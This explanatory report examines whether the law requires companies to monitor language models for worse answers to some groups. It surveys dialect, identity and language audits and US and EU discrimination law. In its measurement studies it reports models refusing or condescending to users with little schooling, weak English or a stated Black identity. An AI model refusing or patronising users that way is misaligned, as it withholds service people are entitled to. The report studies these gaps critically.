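# Legal duties to monitor deployed language models for unequal answer quality

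## What unequal answer quality means and how the law judges unequal treatment

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give some groups of people worse answers than others. Sometimes the groups differ by a trait such as race or national origin, on which many countries forbid discrimination. Companies that release these models therefore need to know whether the law requires them to check for differences in answer quality, and how to do so.

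In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) opened a jacket's page in Amazon's app and asked the company's shopping chatbot, Rufus, the same question in two dialects. Rufus gave the fabric and care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" It gave links to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?", a wording in African American English. A customer who writes the second way has to rephrase the question or go without an answer.

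An answer-quality gap is a difference between groups of users in how often a model answers correctly, completely or at all. Researchers use the term "quality-of-service harm" when a system works less well for some people than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature, lists extra labour, the loss of a service and a feeling of not belonging among the effects of such harms.

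Unequal answer quality is plainest when a model gives some users more wrong answers than others. A model can also refuse, or ask for clarification of a question that was clear enough, which Harvey and colleagues count as "unsureness". Condescension is harder to classify, because a patronising reply may still be accurate, but it often comes with a refusal or a less detailed answer. What counts as good service depends on the product, since a tutoring chatbot that withholds the solution to a homework problem may be doing what its makers intended.

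### Answers and decisions

The better-known kind of algorithmic discrimination concerns decisions about people, as when a bank uses a model to reject a loan application or an employer uses a hiring tool to screen out an applicant. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* classes these as allocative harms, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources in fields such as housing, employment and finance. The person affected may never have used the system.

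An answer-quality gap harms the user, usually without anyone having made a decision about that user, which makes the gap harder to detect. A lender has a record of every application it refused, but a chatbot company has only conversations and does not know which answers were wrong until somebody checks them.

The two harms can occur together. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a welfare benefit may never apply for it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that unequal performance can lead to unequal wages as more workplaces use models. The distinction still matters legally because many anti-discrimination statutes cover only particular fields, such as employment, credit and housing, and a chatbot's answer may fall outside all of them.

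### Three ways a gap arises

A language model can give worse answers because of what users say about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, preceded by different short biographies of the supposed user. On the misconceptions, all three models did worse when the biography described someone with little schooling or weak English. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, also refused such users more often. It declined one technical question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered correctly for other users. The experiment is good evidence that this effect exists, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size today, because the models are now old and the researchers concede that their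 machine-written biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated it.

Memory features can give a chatbot biographical details that few people volunteer when they start a conversation. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT's memory keeps details that users ask it to remember and others that the system selects unprompted, and ChatGPT uses both in later conversations. For *The Personalization Trap* (2025), researchers placed user profiles in the memory of 15 models and tested the models' understanding of emotional situations. Performance changed significantly in 11 of them, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users who faced economic or social barriers.

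A gap can also arise when the user discloses nothing and the model misreads the language. African American English, spoken mainly but not exclusively by African Americans, has its own grammar. One of its regular patterns is leaving out the verb "to be", as in the jacket question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that this variety remains scarce in models' training data. Filtering makes the shortage worse because, according to Harvey and colleagues, the tools that remove harmful material from training data disproportionately flag text by or about minorities.

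*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests of six models whose weights anyone can download. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". This shows a preference for standard English, not a wrong answer. Another test in the paper comes closer to showing misreading. The models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and 15% to 53% of the labels, depending on the model, changed when a standard English translation replaced the original. Some of these changes may come from the translations, which a language model produced.

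*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested the effects of stated identity and dialect separately. One model refused more often when users introduced themselves as Black than when they introduced themselves as White. The extra refusals almost disappeared when users gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English. This result does not rule out errors caused by dialect, because only the instruction was in dialect. The passage the model had to continue was in standard English, so there was little to misread. A company that tests for only one of these effects can easily miss the other.

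The third source of a gap is a difference in the questions people ask. Suppose most users of a tax chatbot have one salary, while recent immigrants more often ask about income from two countries, which is harder to answer correctly. The chatbot could answer each question equally well for everyone and still be wrong more often for immigrants. The company could not tell from the raw error rates in its logs whether the gap came from harder questions or from the chatbot misreading a dialect. It could tell from a matched-prompt test, which uses versions of the same question that differ only in a signal of who is asking. Haq and Saldías also included a separate statistical adjustment for each prompt, so that a prompt's difficulty would not be mistaken for bias.

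However, a model that answers some questions worse because they are harder may still be discriminating. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) points out that minorities may suffer incorrect AI decisions more often, partly because less data about them exists, and that error and discrimination can't be clearly separated. A question about an illness that mainly affects one ethnic group may be hard for a model only because its developers trained it on little text about that illness.

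### Disparate treatment

American law has two main theories of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A model that responds differently because of a user's stated identity comes closest to disparate treatment, at least where changing one word in the user's introduction changes the outcome.

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional harm, so a company can still argue that nobody there intended the behavior its model learned in training. The trait must also be protected, as race and national origin usually are. A lack of schooling, which lowered the scores in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, generally is not.

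The EU's Racial Equality Directive, quoted in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment in a comparable situation "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin". The definition does not require intent, so claimants avoid one of the obstacles they face under American law.

### Disparate impact in three steps

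Disparate impact covers a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. Intent does not matter. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the test with an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall:

1. **Disparity.** The applicants show that the height rule excludes far more women than men.
2. **Justification.** The employer must then show a substantial, legitimate reason for the rule, for example that workers have to reach the top shelves.
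3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicants can still win by proving that another practice, such as providing step stools, would meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

Under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, the employer's justification must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", as the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

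A dialect gap fits disparate impact better than disparate treatment, because the company applies the same model to everyone and dialect is not on any standard list of protected characteristics. But dialect can act as a proxy, meaning information that points to a group membership nobody has recorded. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that AI systems can bypass legal protection through such neutral variables, and disparate impact is the usual way to challenge their use.

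At the disparity step, claimants must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial difference between groups. A statistical disparity alone does not create liability. In employment, federal regulations generally treat a difference as substantial when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. This threshold works poorly for answer quality. If a model is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another, the ratio is 89% and the model passes, even though the second group gets wrong answers three times as often.

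Differences in question difficulty would weaken a claim most at this point. *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that the comparison in hiring cases is with people who were qualified and available for the job, rather than with the population as a whole. The natural equivalent for a chatbot is to compare users who asked similar questions. A claimant with only overall error rates would probably fail.

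Abiri and Towfigh (2026) doubt that the test can work for language models. They argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that a court can isolate and strike down a diploma requirement or a credit threshold, but a generative model's bias comes from its whole architecture and offers no such target. This objection is serious where a gap is spread thinly over everything a model does. It is weaker where testers have found a trigger, such as a missing verb or a profile in memory, because a company can train the model to handle missing verbs or switch off the memory feature. Another reply is to treat the system itself as the practice, as the Leadership Conference does in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) by applying the test to any "apparently neutral system". The Leadership Conference is an advocacy group, and courts may want a more specific practice.

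At the justification step, a company might point to cost, speed or the model's overall quality. Finding an alternative is then a technical problem. Harvey and colleagues think Rufus could improve dramatically for some users if Amazon trained it on common grammatical patterns. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining. This reduced the preference for standard English and largely preserved fluency in it. A claimant would still have to prove that such a fix makes the answers more accurate, which is a different measure from preference or fluency.

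Disparate impact is also losing federal support. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the theory, as agencies have long applied it to employment, may exceed statutory and constitutional limits. The opinion does not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue, according to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. In July the Education Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Supreme Court has since agreed to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, which could affect employment cases too, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

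The European and British counterpart is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation responsible cannot justify it. According to *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), most discrimination by AI systems in the EU is likely to take this form, especially where it is an unintended side effect of training. Courts there weigh all the circumstances before accepting or rejecting a justification.

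### A ban on discrimination and a duty to monitor

All of these theories prohibit discrimination, so a company that never checks its model has not violated them if the model happens to have no gap in answer quality. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) describes British law as working in two stages, first as a rule that guides decisions and then, after a violation, as a set of conditions for liability. Neither stage requires companies to measure anything.

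Monitoring is still prudent under a ban. Where liability does not depend on intent, ignorance is no defence, and a company that finds a gap early can fix it before anyone sues. But an internal report that documents a gap may become the claimant's best evidence, so some companies may prefer not to look for one.

Under an express duty to monitor, failing to monitor is itself a breach, even if answer quality is equal, so a regulator can act without finding a user who got a worse answer. Such duties often take the form of post-market monitoring, the systematic collection and review of data on how a system performs after release. The EU AI Act requires this for certain systems. A general duty to monitor performance may not require comparing groups, depending on how the rule is worded.

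It also matters whether a rule binds the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work or service. Amazon is both for Rufus, which runs on Amazon's own model, but the roles are often split. Abiri and Towfigh describe a chain in which one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use) and a third deploys it. In that chain, the first company caused the scarcity of dialect in the training data, while the third may have written the instructions that make the chatbot refuse. To find out who caused what, Harvey and colleagues suggest building a copy of the chatbot, changing one component at a time and checking when the gap in answer quality changes.

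## How large the measured gaps are

The size of a gap matters to courts, which ask whether a disparity is substantial, and to companies deciding what to look for. Published estimates range from zero to more than 60 percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers varied (a biography, a dialect or a language), how old the model was and how hard the questions were.

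### When users state who they are

Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented their experiment with user biographies in January 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference, but the three models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, date from 2023 and 2024. They used 817 questions about misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science questions from SciQ, and also asked every question without a biography for comparison.

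Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a foreign user with little schooling and weak English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.74% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some refusals to less educated users imitated broken English.

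The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, refused the same users 0.03% and 1.83% of the time, both slightly less often than with no biography. GPT-4's accuracy on the science questions fell slightly but not significantly for less educated users. Among highly educated users, country of origin made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3, while Claude did worse for Iranian users and better for Chinese users than with no biography. A refusal problem in one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another's. Because the biographies were artificial, the 11% figure is not an estimate of what any real group of users experienced.

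In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on six models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They chose factual questions whose correct answers do not depend on who asks, and began each prompt with a one-line self-description. They picked some descriptions at random from a large collection, and these had nothing to do with the question. In one example, an aspiring shipbroker asked about a medical researcher. With these random descriptions, all six models became significantly less accurate on biomedical questions, by between 3 and 22 points, but none changed significantly on graduate-level science questions. On trivia, Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 88% to 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 93%.

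Many of the errors were refusals. One model refused to name the hovercraft's inventor because the question seemed unrelated to the user's career as a professional swimmer. Discrimination law does not protect people on the basis of being shipbrokers or swimmers, so most of these results concern reliability more than equality. The closest match to the biographies about schooling is a comparison that varied the reading level implied by the user's description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 48.5% of the graduate-level questions correctly for users at the basic level and 53.8% for advanced readers. On trivia it scored almost the same for both.

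Haq and Saldías tested the effect of stated race directly by asking two small models to complete about 2,200 Wikipedia sentences for each of six user profiles. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was a Black man than one who said he was a White man, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse a Singaporean. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright policy refusals. Nearly all the others were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, that a user could get past by trying again.

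Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the user who said he was Black. With no introduction, it gave 116 when the instruction was in African American English and 95 when it was in standard English. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way around the model's safety filters, but for African American English, their control group suggests that leaving out the introduction accounts for the whole drop.

### When users write in a dialect

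Harvey and colleagues found the largest gap. They made 720 prompts for Amazon's Rufus from 30 questions, each in standard English and five other dialects, and at four levels of tidiness, from correct punctuation to typos. On questions about a particular product, Rufus failed 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts) when the sentence contained the verb "to be" and 69% of the time (25 of 36) when it did not. The 36 prompts are variants of a few questions, so the 69% is imprecise, but a 63-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

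Across all prompts, Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. No such difference was reported for Appalachian or Chicano English. The Chicano result is weak evidence of equal answer quality, because many of those prompts were identical to the standard English originals.

This design is closer to real use than the biography tests. The researchers typed questions into the shopping app, so they tested the complete product, including its search of Amazon's catalogue. The questions came from Amazon's own lists of what shoppers could ask or had been asking, and users did not have to state an identity. When the app failed on a product question, the shopper did not get information that was on the page.

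Harvey and colleagues claim only that Rufus is biased against text in African American English, since their audit does not show that it served Black customers worse. The questions were rewritten by Multi-VALUE, a program that applies linguists' rules for each dialect, and no speaker of African American English wrote any of them. Speakers may drop "to be" less often when they type to a shopping assistant, and people from other groups may drop it too. To estimate the gap between customers, Amazon would have to know how often each group writes such sentences. If Black customers did so in a tenth of their product questions and other customers never did, the two groups' failure rates would differ by about six points, not 63.

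Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on about 300 problems in each of four subjects. Each problem had a version in standard English and one in African American English. These are GPT-5.5's scores when it reasoned step by step:

| Problems | Standard English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 93.6% | 90.4% | 3.2 |
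| Logic | 80.4% | 76.8% | 3.6 |
| Mathematics | 94.0% | 92.0% | 2.0 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.5 |
| All | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |

The three-point gap raises the share of wrong answers from 8.9% to 12.0%, an increase of about a third. All eight of Yang's models scored lower overall in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 points, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Every model faced the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. There were exceptions within subjects, such as the small Qwen3 8B, which did better on planning problems in the dialect. A more accurate model was not necessarily a more equal one, since GPT-5.5's gap was nearly twice that of the much less accurate Gemma 3 27B.

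### When English is a second language

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the English of the prompt itself instead of describing weak English in a biography. They took real chatbot requests written in Chinese and used a language model to translate each into English at several levels of fluency. 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered 5,000 of these prompts. Another model graded the answers from one to five, using a good translation of the original request as a reference.

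The study scores fluency from one to four on each of five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). Each extra point on one of these scales was associated with an answer score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five, so the difference between the worst and best levels on a single scale is at most about 0.4 points. This is not trivial, since a model ten times as large gained about 0.21 points.

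Some of the gap has little to do with language. A prompt with a low score for content is vague and short of detail, and a human expert would struggle with it too. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, better mechanics still helped, but better grammar was associated with lower scores. The grading model agreed only moderately with human graders, with a correlation of 0.55. The study also used simulated rather than real second-language writing and tested no closed models such as ChatGPT.

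### When an earlier conversation gives the user away

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's conversations with language models instead of simulated users. They took 8,011 conversations with 1,396 people from PRISM, a dataset that records each person's age, gender and ethnicity. They placed each conversation before the same questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and compared the replies of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

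In some of these fields, the replies to Black and White users, or to women and men, showed statistically significant differences on more than half of the questions. But with thousands of conversations, even a tiny shift can be significant. The largest average difference in recommended starting salaries was just over $400. On the yes-or-no questions, the consistent shifts by gender and ethnicity were also small, at most two or three percentage points, judging by the plotted estimates. The researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences are easiest to detect.

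Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Both models were more likely to advise Black, Hispanic and Asian users than White users to see a doctor for the same symptoms, but it is impossible to tell who was worse off without knowing which advice was right. The benefits questions give clearer evidence of harm, because both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified, although gender had no bearing on eligibility.

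The title attributes these differences to the way people talk, but the experiment cannot fully establish that. Some users may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, and different groups may have discussed different subjects. The distinction may matter little to a company whose chatbot has a long conversation history, since any of these could affect the next answer.

### Gaps between languages

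Researchers have tested the newest models more thoroughly for gaps between languages than for other gaps, and several of the results show none. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 specialist-training questions correctly in Spanish and the same 171 in English. Because the model got nearly every question right in both languages, this result is reassuring about such questions but doesn't show whether a gap would appear on harder ones.

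*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), a more demanding test, found no significant difference in accuracy when four models answered 433 questions in Persian and English. The study could reliably detect a gap of five or six points in a model, so it could have missed a three-point gap, the size Yang found for dialect. Each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in only one language. About as many of these were right only in Persian as only in English, so Persian speakers as a group lost little or nothing, though an individual could have got a different answer by switching languages. Some answers would probably also have changed if the same question had been asked twice in one language.

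In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and concluded that the gaps between languages have nearly closed on two standard benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge and reasoning. On a third benchmark, which uses facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, two open-weight models from OpenAI kept only about 82% of their accuracy when the question was in a different language from the page.

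Bajpai and colleagues also warn that raw gaps can be misleading. On the knowledge benchmark, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 2.7 points lower in other languages than in English, and the largest scored 6.4 points lower. Yet the largest kept about 77% of its English accuracy in other languages, while the smallest kept only 58%. The smallest model's gap was narrow because it did badly in every language.

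The gaps also depend on task difficulty. In *XLGoBench* (2026), models scored nearly 100% in every language on the simplest tasks, and gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu. A company that tests its chatbot on easy questions could therefore find equal quality and still give some users worse answers to the questions they most need help with.

The gap between languages can vary widely from model to model, even when average scores match. On the infographic questions in *MInfoVisQA* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% across languages, but the difference between the best and worst language was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. *DeepSEA* (2026) compared English with Southeast Asian languages that have little training text. Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped from 99.2% to 96.4% in mathematics and from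 86.5% to 86.1% in science, while open-weight models dropped far more.

Larger gaps have appeared in tests of agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a set of tasks in simulated apps, such as email and calendars, into ten languages. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The share of tasks solved was lower outside English by 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for the worst of the seven agents.

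Caciolai and colleagues traced only 55% of the gap to real failures by the agents. They attributed 35% to defects in the translated tasks and 10% to errors by the automatic grader. If those shares held for Claude, about five points of its nine-point gap would come from real failures. In *LoWAgent* (2026), web-browsing agents, including one that ran on GPT-6 Luna, also did worse outside English, though closed models lost less than open-weight ones.

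The gaps have narrowed over time. *M-GATE* (2026) compares the translation scores of older and newer models. The average for languages with little training text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was less room to improve.

### What is established for current models

Leading models from 2026 still do worse in some languages, mainly on hard questions and multi-step tasks, and in languages with little training text. Researchers using different methods have found this in several companies' models. Equal scores on some tests are just as well documented, so nobody can assume that a given model does or doesn't have a gap in a given language.

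There is much less evidence on dialect. Yang's result for GPT-5.5 shows that step-by-step reasoning has not removed the problem, but the test used exam-style questions, and GPT-6 has since appeared. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, most such tests have used synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text. That study instead used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, identified the dialect's grammatical features well. This makes it less likely that errors come from failing to understand the dialect, but the study did not test whether the model could answer a speaker's questions correctly.

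The evidence on gaps linked to users' stated identity comes from older or smaller models. The more advanced models that Akpinar and colleagues tested varied less, so refusals on the scale of Claude 3 Opus's are less likely today, though still possible. No published study appears to have measured how often real users from different groups get wrong answers from a current chatbot. OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT conversations comes closest, but it focused mainly on stereotyped replies.

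## Whether American anti-discrimination law applies

No federal civil rights statute gives chatbot users a general right to equally good answers. Congress wrote each statute for a particular setting, such as a restaurant, a contract or a hospital, so the legality of a gap depends on who runs the chatbot and what they use it for. The employment, housing and credit statutes matter only when a chatbot plays a part in hiring, letting or lending. Five others come closest to covering its answers to ordinary users:

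| Statute | Who must comply | Protected traits | Does it reach unintended effects? | Does it require monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title II, Civil Rights Act | Hotels, restaurants and other listed places | Race, color, religion, national origin | Unsettled | No |
| Section 1981 | Anyone who makes contracts | Race, including ancestry | No | No |
| Title VI, Civil Rights Act | Bodies that receive federal money | Race, color, national origin | No longer, at the main funding agencies | No |
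| Americans with Disabilities Act | Businesses open to the public, state and local governments, employers | Disability | Yes | No |
| Section 1557, Affordable Care Act | Federally funded health programs | Race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability | Partly | Partly, for some clinical tools |

### Businesses open to the public

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment. It does not cover most shops, and it predates online services. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained that AOL let other users harass Muslims in its chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia rejected the claim because a chat room is not a physical place. Title II might cover a hotel's booking assistant as part of the hotel, but almost certainly not a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Successful claimants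 can get a court order to stop the discrimination, but not damages.

Section 1981, which dates from 1866, fits a chatbot better. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", and it covers the benefits of a contract as well as the decision to enter one. A paying subscriber has a contract with the chatbot company, and someone who accepted the terms of a free version may have one too. But Section 1981 does not cover discrimination based on sex or disability, or on national origin alone, and the claimant must prove that the discrimination was intentional. Since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the claimant must also prove that race was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the claimant had been of another race.

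A matched-prompt test that varies only the user's stated race, like Haq and Saldías's, is good evidence of but-for cause. It does not show intent, which the claimant would have to prove separately.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers many more businesses than Title II of the Civil Rights Act, including shops, banks and doctors' offices. Appeals courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online, so it applies more clearly to a supermarket's chatbot than to ChatGPT. A business can violate the ADA without intending to discriminate. It may not use methods that "have the effect" of discriminating against disabled people, and it must make reasonable modifications for them. For example, if a bank's voice assistant often misunderstands customers who stammer, the bank may have to give them another way to get the same information, unless that would be an undue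 burden.

The ADA does not require the bank to compare its error rates for disabled and other customers. The detailed federal standards for websites and apps concern access, such as whether a blind person can use a page with a screen reader, so a page can meet them and still give wrong answers. Even these standards are taking effect slowly. In May 2026 the federal health department (HHS, 2026) gave the organisations it funds an extra year to meet its version, which is based on a separate disability law, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act.

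### Title VI and the retreat from disparate impact

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance. Most universities, hospitals, school districts and transit agencies receive some, so Title VI applies to the chatbots they use. It usually doesn't apply to the company that developed the model, because selling software to the government doesn't count as receiving assistance.

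For about 60 years, federal regulations under Title VI also covered discriminatory effects. If a university's chatbot gave worse answers to questions written in African American English, a student could complain to the Education Department without proving intent. The student could not sue over the effect, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot enforce those regulations.

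In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations on effects. Effective December 10, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) deleted two provisions that had applied to bodies the department funds: the general ban on methods that have a discriminatory effect, and a provision that sometimes required affirmative action.

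The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) made the same change in April 2026, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did so in June. The Labor Department's version took effect on July 2, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026), and the health and education departments followed later that month. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with disparate-impact claims against federally funded organizations are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

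The legal case for the retreat starts with the wording of Title VI, which does not mention effects. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. Agencies may issue regulations only to carry out the statute, and the Justice Department argues that a regulation banning what the statute permits does not do that. It also relies on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

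The department's constitutional argument bears directly on monitoring. A funded body may not know about an unintended disparity until it investigates, so the threat of liability forces it to pay for an impact analysis. If the analysis finds a disparity, the body has a reason to even out the results by taking race into account, which the equal protection clause generally forbids.

On the other side, the Court in *Sandoval* assumed that the regulations were valid and decided only who could enforce them. In *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*, Willett describes the repeal as a departure from how the department and the courts had historically read Title VI. Congress also left the regulations in place when it widened the statute's coverage in 1988, although the Justice Department can answer that Congress never added disparate-impact liability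 to Title VI.

The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) argues that discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to identify and remedy without the regulations. The National Center for Youth Law (2026) and other civil rights groups also said the Education Department's failure to let the public comment first was indefensible. The Justice Department had also skipped public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants.

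The argument from the statute's wording is strong, and the current Supreme Court would probably accept it. The constitutional argument is weaker for chatbots than for hiring or admissions. When an employer has one job to fill, a change that helps one group can hurt another. A shopping chatbot can be improved to answer questions like "this here jacket machine washable?" while still answering everyone else, and this doesn't require information about any customer's race.

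The Justice Department kept a regulation under which funded bodies should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programs. A university could comply by recording the race and ethnicity of its chatbot's users, but those records would not show which users received wrong answers. According to Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the repeal is in tension with the Attorney General's own July 2025 guidance, which recommended that funded bodies evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

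An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so both laws still cover discriminatory effects. Regulators did, however, also move away from disparate impact in their credit discrimination rules in 2026.

### Clinical tools under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programs. It covers most hospitals and many insurers, and any provider paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, must comply (DLA Piper, 2024). A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, these include tools that assess health or recommend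 care, but not those used for scheduling, medical coding or staffing.

The regulation covers a chatbot that helps a nurse decide how urgently a patient needs care, but not one that only books appointments. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a hospital that uses a booking chatbot. The regulation does not apply when someone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash, because no hospital or insurer is using the tool.

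The regulation bans discrimination and also requires organisations to make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties bind the hospital or insurer that uses the tool. A company that only develops and sells it has no duty under this regulation.

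The regulation's wording suits a formula better than a language model. One older equation for kidney function uses whether the patient is Black as an input. A chatbot takes free text, such as a doctor's note that begins "58-year-old Black woman". That note arguably supplies race, sex and age, but a patient's message in African American English does not measure race. DLA Piper observed that the regulation did not directly address implicit bias. On a narrow reading, the regulation requires a hospital to identify a tool that uses recorded race, but not one that misreads a dialect.

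A 2025 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health-care organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, supports a broader reading. One of its examples is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen and can overestimate it in patients with darker skin. An oximeter has no input for race, yet the letter treats it as a tool whose risks may require mitigation. A chatbot that works less well for speakers of a dialect poses a similar problem. But the letter is guidance from the last days of the Biden administration, and a hospital could argue that the text of the regulation outweighs it.

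The letter lists real-world audits and monitoring for discrimination among the ways to reduce risk, but requires neither. It also suggests checking whether a tool's output changes with a patient's recorded race or sex, which a hospital could do for a chatbot by using prompts that differ only in those details. The Office for Civil Rights expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice, and McDermott notes that the office does not specify how often to assess a tool. A hospital might therefore comply by training staff to question a chatbot's advice, without comparing answer quality between groups.

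These duties took effect on May 1, 2025 and still apply. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, which HHS no longer applies to unintended effects. It is therefore less clear how far Section 1557's ban still covers unintended racial effects, though LeadingAge describes the July change as limited to Title VI. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk do not mention intent, so they should still apply either way.

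### When language or schooling counts

None of the five statutes prohibits discrimination based on little schooling or weak English. Schooling can still matter through disparate impact, as it did in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer required a high school diploma for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black than White workers, and it had not shown that the diploma predicted performance. The Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful under Title VII. A chatbot user with little schooling would similarly need to show that the gap in answer quality mainly affects a protected group, and that the claim falls under a statute that prohibits discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination.

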